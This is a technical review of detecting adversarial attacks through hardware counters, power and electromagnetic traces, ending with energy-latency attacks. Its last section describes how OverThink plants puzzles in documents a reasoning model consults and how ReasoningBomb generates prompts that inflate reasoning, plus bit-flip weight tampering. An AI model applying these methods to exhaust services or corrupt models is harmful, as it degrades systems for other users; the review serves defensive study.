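For detecting PGD, FGSM and heavy salt-and-pepper noise, the most useful of Bouhlal and Brust's profiling features came from the network's map of ship probabilities, which they summarised by its mean, maximum and standard deviation. The operation times were less informative, so the AUCs of 0.889 for PGD and 0.710 for FGSM are weak evidence that an attack changes how the network runs.

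The map should reveal these alterations, because they damage the network's output. In the paper's example of an FGSM attack, the network no longer marks a ship that it marked correctly before. An operator who can read the probabilities can calculate the same statistics without monitoring the hardware. The paper takes the profiling scores as a sign that altered images affect the model's runtime behaviour, but its ranking of the features gives little support for that.

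The paper doesn't report an AUC for operation times alone. Using both map statistics and operation times, the profiling classifier reached only 0.521 to 0.530 for colour inversion and the weaker blur and noise, so the times probably don't carry a strong signal for these alterations.

The team let PGD change each pixel by up to five times as much as FGSM, so PGD's higher score may come from the larger change and not from the method. Testing both with the same ε would settle this.

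### Looking at the image instead

Image statistics, which can be computed before the network runs, detected the altered pictures almost perfectly. For most alterations, the best features measured fine texture or the amount of detail at different spatial frequencies. Colour inversion leaves those features largely unchanged, so the classifier relied on the average brightness of each colour channel to detect it.

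One reason for caution is that the statistics included the image's file size and the error from recompressing it as a JPEG. A photograph that has already been JPEG-compressed usually changes little when recompressed, whereas fresh noise makes the change larger. The recompression error was especially useful for FGSM. If the clean and altered images had been saved differently, the classifier could have learned partly from how the files were saved. Loading every clean image and saving it again in the same way as the altered ones would rule this out.

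The classifier also trained on the same alteration it later had to detect, and the study included neither DeepFool nor Carlini-Wagner, two attacks that search for very small changes. Bouhlal and Brust cite earlier work in which frequency statistics detected FGSM and PGD well but were less successful against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. However, Zoppi and Ceccarelli reported some of their highest scores for DeepFool on MNIST and a Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. If those scores hold up, GPU readings might detect attacks that image statistics miss. Testing this would require running both kinds of detector on the same images, which neither study did for these attacks.

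### What finer measurements might change

Bouhlal and Brust attribute their null result to background activity and the subtlety of the alterations, but subtlety can't explain all their data. Full colour inversion changes almost every pixel drastically, and the stronger blur removes most fine detail, yet the board readings gave AUCs of 0.491 and 0.484. A better explanation for those cases is that the network performs the same operations for any image, and any remaining difference in power or timing is too small for tegrastats to detect.

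Coarse readings can still distinguish one program from another. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) compared several workloads on an NVIDIA L40S GPU. Training a model drew 349 watts, while RowHammer, an attack that repeatedly accesses memory to corrupt nearby data, drew 237 watts, although both showed 100% utilization. These programs make very different demands on the chip, whereas a clean photograph and an altered one go through the same network.

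The team proposes tools that measure only the inference process. Counting cache misses for that process, as AdvHunter does on a CPU, would exclude most other programs' activity, and timing each GPU kernel would show small differences that disappear in a board-wide average. Power and temperature are harder to isolate because the sensors measure everything on the same power line or part of the chip. The operator would have to shut down other programs or measure background levels separately.

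Isolating the process may not be enough. The operation times from PyTorch Profiler already came from the inference process alone, and they added little.

A positive control would make the next null result easier to interpret. The experimenter could add one small layer to the network for half of the runs, or slightly enlarge half of the images, and check whether the detector picks up the extra work. If it doesn't, the readings are too coarse or too noisy to support any conclusion about attacks. If it reliably detects an extra 1% of computation but still can't recognise altered images, the attack must affect those readings less than the extra computation does.

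## Activity counters built into AI accelerators

AI accelerators, chips designed to run neural networks, have their own performance counters. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), these count events such as memory accesses and floating-point operations, and engineers use them for debugging and performance tuning. A clean photograph and an altered one produce nearly the same counter totals. Users can also reset the counters, which is a problem if the user might be the attacker.

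A different approach is to design counters that summarize the numbers a network computes. *Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters* (Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia, 2025) proposes a system called SAMURAI. Its AI Performance Counter (APC) records statistics for each layer while the network processes an input. TANTO, a small classifier on the same chip, then uses those statistics to decide whether the input was adversarial.

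### What SAMURAI records

Most of the useful statistics describe activations, the numbers that a layer passes on to the next.

| Recorded by the APC | Does it depend on the pixel values of a fixed-size image? |
|---|---|
| Number and share of zeros in a layer's output | Yes |
| Average, largest and smallest activation in a dense layer | Yes |
| Entropy, a measure of how spread out the values are | Yes |
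| Number of multiplications and other operations | No |
| Operations or images per second | Barely, unless the chip skips zeros |

To calculate entropy, the counter can sort a layer's activations into bins. If a share pₖ of them falls in bin k, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Suppose a layer's eight outputs for a clean image are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 and 12. The share of zeros is 75%, the average is 2 and, with one bin per distinct value, the entropy is 1.06 bits. An attack that changes the first output from 0 to 9 lowers the share of zeros to 62.5%, raises the average to 3.125 and raises the entropy to 1.55 bits. Real layers have thousands of outputs, so changing one has far less effect, but an attack usually changes many.

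These statistics leave out which neurons produced which values. If the same eight numbers came from different neurons, the record would be identical, even though the next layer might respond very differently.

### How TANTO decides

TANTO is a supervised detector. The team ran clean images and copies altered with DeepFool through a network, then trained a classifier to separate the two sets of records. The networks were VGG-16, ResNet-18 and AlexNet, and the images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. After training, TANTO classifies the record for each new input and can raise an alert or stop the computation.

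The team tried six types of classifier. The best was usually an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence in order (here presumably the layers). Its accuracy was 96–98% across the nine combinations of network and dataset, so the abstract's figure of "up to 97%" is close to the LSTM's average and slightly below its best result. Logistic regression, which adds up the statistics with fixed weights, reached 91–95%, so most of the signal doesn't depend on complicated patterns.

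Rahaman and colleagues tested only one attack, DeepFool. They report accuracy but no false-positive rate, and they don't describe how they divided the records between training and testing. If the detector made mistakes equally often on clean and altered images, an accuracy of 97% would mean a false-positive rate of 3%, or about one false alarm per second for a camera that records 30 frames per second.

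Using DeepFool may have made detection easier, because it stops once the label flips, which usually leaves the probabilities of the old and new labels nearly equal. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 97% and "dog" 3% for the original picture, then 49% and 51% for the altered one, the entropy of its output rises from 0.19 to 1.00 bits. SAMURAI's metrics include this entropy, so TANTO may partly be detecting low confidence. An operator who can read the network's probabilities could do that without a new chip. A detector that relies on low confidence would also flag ordinary pictures that the network classifies with low confidence, and it might miss an attack that continues until the network is confident in the wrong label.

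Retraining TANTO without the last layer's statistics would show how much they contribute to detection. Testing it on clean images that the network classifies with low confidence would show whether it can tell them from attacks.

### Software results and hardware costs

SAMURAI's experiments emulated the counters in software. The paper includes a design for the APC, with a controller and its own memory, but the team collected the statistics through hooks, pieces of code that read each layer's output as the network runs. The accuracy figures therefore show how well a classifier could do if a chip recorded these statistics exactly. The abstract also claims that SAMURAI significantly outperforms conventional software approaches, but the experiments compare only the six classifiers with one another, all using the same records.

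The paper gives no figures for chip area or power. It reports a delay overhead of 3.9–20.7%, calculated by dividing TANTO's running time by the combined time of the network and TANTO. Dividing by the original inference time, as is usual, gives 4.1–26.1%. For ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100, TANTO adds 0.365 seconds to an inference of 1.4 seconds, an increase of 26.1%. In every row of the table, the combined time is exactly the network's time plus TANTO's, with no time added for recording the statistics.

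Other work suggests that a chip could record them with little extra area or power. *Bryt* (2023) describes a general-purpose analysis unit that can build histograms of the values in a deep-learning model, which is most of what an entropy counter needs. In a prototype design for a 7-nanometre process, the unit took up less than 1% of the chip's area and used less than 25 milliwatts.

### Activations are not hardware events

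SAMURAI's performance counters record zero counts, averages and entropy, which describe the result of a computation. CPU performance counters instead record microarchitectural events, such as cache misses, branches and clock cycles, which describe how the processor carried out the computation. Anyone with access to the network's activations could calculate SAMURAI's statistics on any machine, as the team did in its experiments.

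SAMURAI's accuracy therefore doesn't show that cache or branch counters would detect DeepFool. In the example with eight outputs, the change from 0 to 9 alters three of the activation statistics but might not alter an ordinary processor's cache and instruction counts. The two kinds of measurement would be related on an accelerator that skips zeros.

Activation statistics are also much less noisy, because other programs and chip temperature don't change the result of a multiplication. With the same weights, input and order of arithmetic, an accelerator should produce the same activation record every time. Averaging repeated runs would therefore not help here, though it might explain part of the conflict over CPU counters. The remaining difficulty is variation among normal images.

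Counters built into a chip could still help someone who owns a device with a sealed model, because the chip could summarize activations that the owner can't read. But the chip's designer has to include them, so they can't help with devices already in use.

Researchers have also proposed new counters for hardware events. *ShadowScope* (2025) adds monitoring circuits to a GPU and compares each kernel's activity with a record of normal execution, with an average slowdown of 4.6%. Its tests cover attacks such as buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory and can change what the kernel does. Adversarial examples don't alter the kernels in this way, so success against buffer overflows wouldn't carry over to them.

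### Ptolemy and the path through the network

*Ptolemy* (2020), an earlier design by Gan, Qiu and colleagues, records which neurons are active. It identifies the neurons that contribute most to the network's answer and compares them with those that normally lead to the same answer.

The basic method starts at the output neuron for the predicted class and works backwards layer by layer. For example, that neuron's value might be 10, the sum of contributions of 5, 3, 1 and 1. With a threshold of 60%, the method keeps the two neurons that contributed 5 and 3, because 5 alone is less than 60% of 10. It then repeats this step for each neuron it kept. The resulting activation path records a one for every important neuron and a zero for every other.

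Before deployment, the defender builds a path for each class by combining the paths of its correctly classified training images. The class path includes every neuron that was important for at least one of those images. Class paths grow little after about 100 images. When a new image arrives, the detector measures how much of its path lies within the path of the predicted class. A small classifier then decides whether the overlap is too low, which would indicate a mismatch between the image's internal activity and its predicted label.

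The team found that class paths differed considerably. The average similarity between two classes was 36.2% for ten ImageNet classes in AlexNet and 61.2% for the ten CIFAR-10 classes in ResNet-18. Even the most similar pair among all 1,000 ImageNet classes had a similarity of only 44%. This is encouraging for detecting attacks that swap one breed of dog for another, at least when the detector can identify individual neurons.

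Collecting this detail takes a lot of memory and computation. The basic method stores every intermediate product, which multiplies memory use by 9 to 420. In software, path extraction added an overhead of 15.4 times inference on AlexNet and 50.7 times on ResNet-50. Gan and colleagues reduced the overhead by selecting neurons as each layer finishes, comparing values with a fixed threshold instead of sorting them, and checking only some layers. With these shortcuts and extra circuits in the accelerator, they report a slowdown of as little as 2%, and detection accuracy equal to or better than that of earlier methods. They also tested the detector against attackers who knew about it, which the SAMURAI experiments did not do.

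SAMURAI should need much less storage because it keeps only a few numbers per layer. Running both detectors on the same DeepFool images would show how much the missing detail reduces accuracy, particularly for attacks that leave the network's confidence high.

### The same counters for altered weights

In *BARE-AI* (2026), Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues use AI Performance Counters to detect changes to the model itself. An attacker who can disturb a device's memory may be able to flip bits in the stored weights. In an earlier attack that the paper cites, flipping 13 of 93 million bits cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. Damaged weights produce unusual activations, so the team trained a detector, PULSE, to recognise these activations. It uses SAMURAI's statistics and several new ones, including how far the activations have drifted from a stored normal profile.

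PULSE detected 88–96% of attacks on three ImageNet classifiers. Results for language models ranged from 74% to 95%. Bit flips that barely change a weight were harder to detect, with an accuracy of 70–75% and a false-positive rate of 10–15%. The team also ranked the loss high among useful features, but calculating it normally requires the correct answer, which a deployed monitor doesn't have. Laboratory scores that relied on the loss could therefore be too high.

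*BARE-AI* reports the hardware overheads that the SAMURAI paper lacks. In a design for a 28-nanometre process, the counters and detector added 3.4–3.9% to the accelerator's area, about 2.5% to its energy use and 9–12% to inference time. The area percentages depend on an estimate of the accelerator's size, which the team scaled from an older chip. Reducing the counters to about 20 gave 93.6% accuracy and a 6.3% delay.

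However, the paper reports accuracy for one detector and hardware overhead for another. The team measured accuracy in software on a GPU, with three classifiers voting together, but the hardware design contains one very small neural network trained to imitate them. That network's accuracy hasn't been measured, so the paper doesn't show that it detects attacks as well as the three classifiers.

The counters don't detect every kind of tampering. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested similar statistics on models running on compromised software and got an AUC of 0.492, no better than guessing.

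### A damaged model or a strange input?

SAMURAI attributes unusual activations to the input, while *BARE-AI* attributes them to the weights. Neither paper tests one detector on both adversarial images and altered weights. PULSE learned to separate healthy models from damaged ones, so it might classify a healthy model as damaged when the input is an adversarial or unfamiliar image. *BARE-AI* leaves robustness to harmless changes in the data for future work.

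A wrong diagnosis could do harm, because PULSE judges the model from a single input and an alarm can trigger a repair. The repair finds the layers with the most unusual activations and replaces their extreme weights with the layer's average. In a healthy layer with a million weights that follow a bell curve, replacing those more than three standard deviations from the average would change about 2,700 weights. PULSE keeps no copy of the originals. An attacker who can trigger repairs with strange images could therefore use the defence to damage the model.

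A strange input affects one inference, whereas an altered weight remains until someone reloads the model. After an alarm, the chip could therefore run a few stored reference images and compare their activation records with earlier records of the same images. Because these records have almost no run-to-run noise, even a small difference would suggest a fault in the weights or the chip. If every record matched, the input would be the more likely cause. The reference images would have to be varied, because an altered weight has no effect when the neuron feeding it outputs zero.

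Comparing a checksum of the weights with a stored value would be more direct and would catch nearly any flipped bit. It requires reading the whole model from memory, which may be too slow for every input but is reasonable after an alarm and before any repair.

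## Power and electromagnetic measurements

Only a chip's designer can add counters like SAMURAI's, but anyone with physical access to a device can measure its power draw or the electromagnetic field around it. These measurements can show differences that don't appear in event counts, because the current a multiplication draws depends on the numbers being multiplied, while a counter adds one for every multiplication.

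### Why the same instruction draws different power

A digital chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage, and switching between the two moves electric charge. The power that a chip draws in a clock cycle therefore depends partly on how many bits change. A common model is

$$P = a\cdot d(v_{\text{old}}, v_{\text{new}}) + b + \text{noise}$$

where v_old is the value in a register, v_new is the value that replaces it, and d is the number of bits that differ between them. The constant a is the power per changed bit, and b covers everything that doesn't depend on the data.

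Suppose a register holds zero and the program loads a pixel into it. In binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so loading 127 changes seven bits and loading 128 changes one. An FGSM step that raises the pixel from 127 to 128 leaves the instruction and the memory address the same, but six fewer bits change. Raising it from 128 to 129 would add one changed bit, so power doesn't rise steadily with the size of the perturbation.

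Many of these differences cancel out in the total for a whole layer. A trace of power over time can separate them, which is its main advantage over a single reading per inference.

A shunt is a resistor that turns a chip's supply current into a measurable voltage. With a 10-ohm shunt, a 1-milliamp change in current changes the voltage by 10 millivolts. Changing currents also produce an electromagnetic field, which a nearby probe can pick up without touching the circuit. Both recordings include whatever the chip is doing besides running the model.

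### EMShepherd

In *EMShepherd*, Ding, Gongye and colleagues (2023) recorded electromagnetic emissions from an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, set up as a neural-network accelerator. They tested a small network, LeNet-5, on Fashion MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes) and a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10.

The detector cuts each recording into segments and converts each segment into a spectrogram, which shows the strength of different frequencies over time. It keeps only frequencies near the accelerator's 150 MHz clock. For each segment, a separate neural network guesses the class of the input image from the spectrogram alone.

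Finally, the detector checks whether this set of guesses is normal for the label that the accelerator produced. For each label, it has a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input. Ding and colleagues trained each autoencoder on the guesses for normal pictures with that label and included no attacks in the training data. The autoencoders rebuild familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is large.

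The individual guesses were right only 56–70% of the time for the six longest segments of a LeNet-5 recording, and no more than 38% of the time for most other segments. Even unreliable guesses can help detect anomalous inputs, though. If the guess for a segment is normally split between "sneaker" and "sandal", a confident guess of "shirt" is suspicious.

The table shows the share of attacks that the detector caught on Fashion MNIST when it flagged 10% of normal images. Both attack methods used Euclidean distance to measure the size of the perturbation and were designed to produce a particular label.

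| Label the attack aimed for | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirt | 74.9% | 72.4% |
| Coat | 67.4% | 100% |
| Shirt | 68.0% | 65.6% |
| Each of the other seven | 99.5–100% | 100% |
| Average | 91.0% | 93.8% |

MagNet, the best of four software detectors on PGD, averaged 86%, and a different detector averaged 82% on Carlini-Wagner. MagNet caught more PGD attacks than EMShepherd on all three difficult labels, but unlike EMShepherd, it needs access to the input image.

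The difficult labels are all tops, which look alike and probably activate the network in similar ways. Each label's attacks came equally from the other nine classes, so the averages may understate how often the detector misses attacks from similar classes. If every missed PGD attack on the T-shirt label began as a pullover, a coat or a shirt, the detector missed about three-quarters of the attacks from those classes.

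A network trained to resist FGSM still labelled FGSM-altered pictures correctly, and EMShepherd flagged only 5.1% of them. At the same threshold, it flagged every Carlini-Wagner attack, which did change the label. This is good evidence that EMShepherd mainly detects a mismatch between the network's activity and the label, rather than the perturbation itself.

Ding and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms. With rates in place of counts, the formula is

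$$F_1=\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{TPR}+\tfrac12(\text{FPR}+1-\text{TPR})}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Averaged over the ten Fashion MNIST labels, the score was 0.94 to 0.97 for three versions of PGD, 0.94 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.92 for DeepFool. DeepFool may be the hardest because it often pushes a picture into a similar class.

On CIFAR-10, the team tested only one version of PGD, and F1 ranged from 0.821 for the label "horse" to 0.906 for "deer". The paper describes this as close to 100% detection with some false positives. If the detector caught every attack at the threshold used for these scores, the formula gives false-positive rates of 44% for "horse" and 21% for "deer". For the larger network, the abstract's claim of a 100% detection rate on most types of attack therefore needs to be qualified by these false-positive rates.

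The sampling rate may be part of the reason. On Fashion MNIST, the guesser for the opening segment was right 65% of the time at 2 billion samples per second but only 32% at 1 billion. The team recorded the CIFAR-10 network at the lower rate because it took longer to run and their storage and processing capacity were limited.

The detector also took 169 milliseconds after each inference to reach a decision. It used VGG-11 networks, each much larger than the LeNet-5 whose emissions they analysed.

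### Currents in an analog array

Moitra and Panda (2021) propose *DetectX*, a detector for chips that multiply with analog currents. These chips store weights as conductances and apply inputs as voltages, so the current in each column is a weighted sum of the inputs. DetectX adds up the sizes of these currents in the first layer. Altered inputs had slightly higher totals, but the difference was too small for reliable detection, so Moitra and Panda retrained the network on clean and altered images to widen it.

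In simulations, DetectX achieved an AUC of 0.895 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the AUC fell to 0.65 for the weakest attack. Retraining the network and rejecting inputs together reduced the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that the system accepted and labelled correctly from 87% to 80.1%. The main tests assumed ideal components. The currents DetectX measures are the network's own intermediate results, so it has more in common with SAMURAI than with an external power measurement.

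### AdvScan's recordings and templates

AdvScan needs neither retraining nor a large detector. Paul and Zuzak tested it on two STM32 microcontrollers, one with an Arm Cortex-M4 core and the other with a Cortex-M33. Both ran three small models, one each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Speech Commands (a set of spoken keywords).

The team used a 10-ohm shunt and recorded only the model's final layer, which turns a list of features into one score per class. They chose this layer because it gave the clearest sign of an anomaly when they recorded a picture altered with PGD at every layer of two models. The choice of layer therefore depended on an attack, although the templates contain none.

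Ding and colleagues found the opposite pattern on their FPGA, where most segments from the late layers carried no information about the image's class. The hardware may explain the difference. An FPGA does many of a layer's multiplications at once and finishes a small layer quickly, whereas a microcontroller does them nearly one at a time, so each multiplication affects the trace more.

AdvScan band-pass filters every trace, keeping only frequencies within 10 kHz of 26.25 MHz. Paul and Zuzak chose that frequency because all their traces had a peak there, which they attribute to the processor's regular activity. In their example, filtering made single traces from a normal and an altered picture visibly different.

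For each class, the template and its reference correlations come from 101 or 150 normal inputs, depending on the experiment. AdvScan uses the Pearson correlation:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the voltages at moment i in the template and the other trace, and ā and b̄ are their averages. Two traces with the same shape have a correlation of 1, even if one has larger swings or a higher average voltage.

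The filter's 20 kHz band means it takes roughly 50 microseconds to respond to a change, but a trace from the team's external recorder lasts only 48 microseconds, so the filtered signal must be close to a steady wave. Correlation ignores the wave's height, so the result probably depends mostly on when its peaks occur. At 26.25 MHz, shifting one of two identical waves by 5 nanoseconds lowers their correlation from 1 to about 0.68. Different data might cause such a shift, but so might a tiny change in when the recording starts.

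The filter also doesn't fit the version of AdvScan that runs entirely on the microcontroller. The chip's built-in converter takes just over 5 million samples per second, so its recordings can represent frequencies only up to about 2.6 MHz. The paper doesn't describe another filter for these recordings or report their detection results separately.

Running AdvScan on the chip raises the time to a checked prediction from 0.96 to 2.62 milliseconds. With a separate chip, the total ranges from 12.6 to 871 milliseconds depending on the connection, but these totals use calculated rather than measured transfer times.

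### The problem with the test statistic

The paper prints the usual formula for a one-sample t-test:

$$t=\frac{\bar x-\mu_0}{s/\sqrt n}$$

In the standard version of this test, x̄, s and n would be the mean, standard deviation and number of the normal correlations, and μ₀ would be the new input's correlation. Suppose 149 normal correlations average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a new normal input gives 0.88. It is one standard deviation below average, which is unremarkable, but the formula gives

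$$t=\frac{0.90-0.88}{0.02/\sqrt{149}}\approx 12.2$$

The p-value is then far below AdvScan's cutoff of 1 in 100,000, and the detector flags the input.

Dividing by √n is correct for testing whether the *average* of n new measurements has shifted. *Michscan* (2025), Paul and Zuzak's earlier check for altered models, does run a known input several times and tests the results together, using a different statistical test. AdvScan judges a single trace, and single traces vary much more than averages. A suitable formula for one new correlation r is

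$$t=\frac{r-\bar r}{s\sqrt{1+1/n}}$$

where r̄ is the average of the n normal correlations. In the example, t is then about −1 and the input passes.

The table compares the two formulas, assuming the correlations follow a bell curve. The last column uses 6,400 normal inputs, which is probably how many the evaluation contained.

| Formula | Distance from average that triggers an alarm, in standard deviations | Expected false-positive rate | Expected false alarms in 6,400 normal inputs |
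|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, n = 100 | 0.47 | 64% | about 4,100 |
| Printed, n = 149 | 0.37 | 71% | about 4,500 |
| For a single new trace | about 4.6 | 0.001% | 0.06 |

The standard reading of the printed formula is therefore inconsistent with an evaluation that had no false alarms, unless the normal test inputs varied far less than the normal reference inputs. This reading also conflicts with the paper's statement that normal inputs typically have high p-values.

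The team's software most likely used something close to the single-trace formula. The paper says elsewhere that AdvScan needs a single measurement, "n = 1", and setting n = 1 in the printed formula removes the √n problem if s still comes from the reference traces. The paper also reverses the inequalities in its two hypotheses, so another notation error would not be surprising. Only the code or the individual correlations could confirm this explanation.

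Even with the single-trace formula, the stated confidence depends on the shape of the distribution. Paul and Zuzak checked 100 correlations for each CIFAR-10 class and found no significant departure from a bell curve, but 100 values provide very little evidence about events expected once in 100,000. If extreme correlations are more common than a bell curve predicts, false alarms will be too.

### What 40 misses and no false alarms mean

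The paper doesn't state how many of its 318,400 test inputs were normal, but the totals for each dataset suggest 100 per class. MNIST has ten classes, so 100 attacks for every combination of original class, wrong label and attack method would make 10 × 9 × 5 × 100 = 45,000 attacks. Adding 100 normal inputs per class gives exactly the reported 46,000. The same calculation matches the totals for the other two datasets.

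| Dataset | Inputs per chip | Probable normal inputs per chip | Missed attacks, Cortex-M4 | Missed attacks, Cortex-M33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46,000 | 1,000 | 7 | 3 |
| Speech Commands | 67,200 | 1,200 | 15 | 9 |

On this reading, there were no false alarms in about 6,400 normal inputs, rather than in 318,400. That is still a strong result, but the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,100, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a camera that processes 30 frames per second would raise a false alarm every 71 seconds on average.

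The low number of misses would also require attacks to differ greatly from normal inputs. With the single-trace formula, the detector misses any attack within about 4.6 standard deviations of the normal average. If attacks vary as much as normal inputs do, the average attack would have to be about 8 standard deviations away to produce 40 misses in 312,000. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that filtering separates normal and altered inputs imperfectly. The printed formula would make the low number of misses easy to explain, but not the absence of false alarms.

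The paper omits two details that could affect both numbers. It doesn't report whether the team recorded normal and altered inputs in mixed order. If they recorded them in separate sessions, a timing difference of a few nanoseconds between sessions might separate the two groups. The paper also doesn't report whether the normal inputs included any that the model misclassified. A detector that responds to a mismatch between activity and label, as EMShepherd seems to, should flag some of those.

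An experiment meant to explain the signal has a similar gap. The team altered pictures of the digit 0 so that the model labelled them 6, and found that both the final layer's activations and the power trace became unusual. But they measured how far the activations were from those of normal zeros. The activations for genuine sixes would also be far from those of normal zeros, so the experiment needed genuine sixes as a control.

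Paul and Zuzak also simulated an attacker who knows the threshold and weakens the perturbation until the alarm stops. In 500 runs per attack method, the model's label was correct again every time the alarm stopped. But this attacker changed only the perturbation's strength and did not search for a perturbation that would produce a normal-looking power trace.

### Why the results may not carry over to servers

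In AdvScan's experiments, trigger signals marked the start and end of the final layer. A customer with a sealed model can't add these signals. Paul and Zuzak suggest finding the layer by its pattern in a longer trace, but they didn't test this. A server operator can change the software to add trigger signals, but the CPU only queues work for the GPU, so a signal from the CPU doesn't mark exactly when a kernel runs. This imprecision could matter because AdvScan's correlations may be sensitive to timing errors of a few nanoseconds.

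The signal is also harder to detect on a large chip. If 10,000 arithmetic units work at once and each one's power varies independently by 1% with its data, the total varies by only 0.01%. With real inputs, the variations are not independent, so the figure could be higher, but other activity on a GPU adds much more noise than there is on a microcontroller.

Recording enough detail would also require a very high sampling rate. EMShepherd needed 2 billion samples per second for a 150 MHz chip, or about 13 per clock cycle. At the same ratio, a GPU running at 1.5 GHz would need 20 billion per second, which is 240 million samples for a language-model step of 12 milliseconds. The power readings in NVIDIA's own tools change only about ten times a second, which is too slow to replace these measurements.

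Each AdvScan template is made for one combination of model and device. It has to be recorded again if either changes, and periodically as the hardware ages. AdvScan built new templates for each microcontroller and didn't test whether a template from one chip works on another of the same type, or how long a template stays valid. At 150 normal recordings per class, a model with 1,000 classes would need 150,000 recordings per device. A data centre would have to repeat that for every GPU unless GPUs could share templates.

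AdvScan and EMShepherd also assume that each recording belongs to one input with one predicted label. Batching violates this assumption because no single label's template applies to the power draw of a whole batch. Ding and colleagues propose EMShepherd for devices that the user can physically reach and explicitly exclude cloud services.

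## Inputs that make a model do more work

Some attackers try to make a model use extra time or energy to drain a battery, delay other users or run up someone's bill. Hardware signals should be strongest for these attacks, because the extra work is the attacker's goal.

### Where the extra work comes from

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of time and energy to process. One reason is how software splits text into tokens. With a common English vocabulary, the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes 4 tokens. With a single typing error it becomes 7, and a string of the same length that alternates letters and slashes becomes 16.

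Output length usually matters more, because a language model runs once for every token it generates. If the attacker can delay the token that ends the answer, the model keeps running until it reaches a limit. Each token also occupies memory in the key-value cache until the request finishes. A model with 36 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head, at two bytes per number, stores 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes per token. A request with 32,000 tokens then holds 4.7 GB, and six such requests would fill a GPU that has 27 GB of free memory.

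Some image models also do more work on some inputs than on others. In a network with early exits, an attacker can keep the network's confidence low at every exit so that all its layers run. Object detectors propose many candidate boxes and then remove duplicates. If the software compares every pair, 100 boxes require 4,950 comparisons and 10,000 boxes require about 50 million. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) covers attacks on object detectors and on networks that adapt their computation to the input. On chips that skip zeros, an attacker can also look for an image that produces fewer zeros.

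### The first sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for inputs that make a model do more work. In each round, the algorithm kept the inputs that caused the most work, then combined and altered them for the next round. It selected inputs only by how much work they caused and did not require the model's answer to stay the same, although *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* describes sponge examples as preserving the predicted class.

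The table compares random text and sponge examples with ordinary text of the same size, on a GPU.

| Task | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge | Time, sponge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar (CoLA), shortest inputs | 1.06× | 1.11× | 0.92× |
| Resolving pronouns (WSC), longest inputs | 13.5× | 26.6× | 20.6× |
| English–German translation (WMT16) | 1.55× | 27.8× | 24.2× |

The size of the signal depends on the task. In the pronoun task, random text also used far more energy than ordinary text, so an energy alarm could go off for a corrupted file as well as for an attack.

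The team also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service with 50-character inputs, which raised the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. This 6,000-fold increase may be partly due to an unusually fast baseline. Ordinary translations took far longer than 1 millisecond on the team's own GPU, and the team suspected that Azure was caching some answers.

Image classifiers were much harder to slow down, because they resize every picture and run the same layers on it. The attack could only reduce the number of zero activations, which raised energy use by 1–3% on a simulated chip that skips zeros. The team could not reliably observe the difference on a GPU. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) later examined pictures with uniform surfaces and derived simpler attacks with a similar effect.

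### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and harder problems tend to take more steps. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid puzzles in documents that a model consults to answer a user's question. The model solved the puzzle, then answered the question as usual. The most effective puzzles had many small steps that the model could check. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on Sudoku, compared with 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

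The table shows average results for OpenAI's o1 on two sets of factual questions, SQuAD and FreshQA. Each SQuAD question comes with a short passage, while the FreshQA questions were tested with long web articles.

| Condition | Input tokens | Reasoning tokens | Reasoning tokens per input token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, normal | 160 | 160 | 1.0 |
| SQuAD, attacked | 490 | 7,440 | 15.2 |
| FreshQA, normal | 7,270 | 570 | 0.08 |
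| FreshQA, attacked | 7,600 | 7,150 | 0.94 |

On SQuAD, o1 answered every question correctly with or without the attack, and its visible answers stayed at 30 to 40 tokens, so a user would notice only the delay. Newer models were not more resistant. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, generated about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short, natural-sounding prompts that cause long reasoning. Ten models generated an average of 18,759 tokens in response to these prompts, six to seven times as many as for ordinary prompts. In a simulation with a limit of 32,000 tokens per response, malicious requests made up 10% of traffic but took 64.3% of computing time. Each malicious request must therefore have used about 16 times as much computing time as a normal one, so the simulation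 assumed a larger gap than the average token counts suggest.

When Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb on o1 with FreshQA questions, it raised the average number of reasoning tokens only from about 920 to 1,100. Liu and colleagues designed ReasoningBomb for an attacker who queries the model directly, so this test may not have suited it.

### Filling the cache

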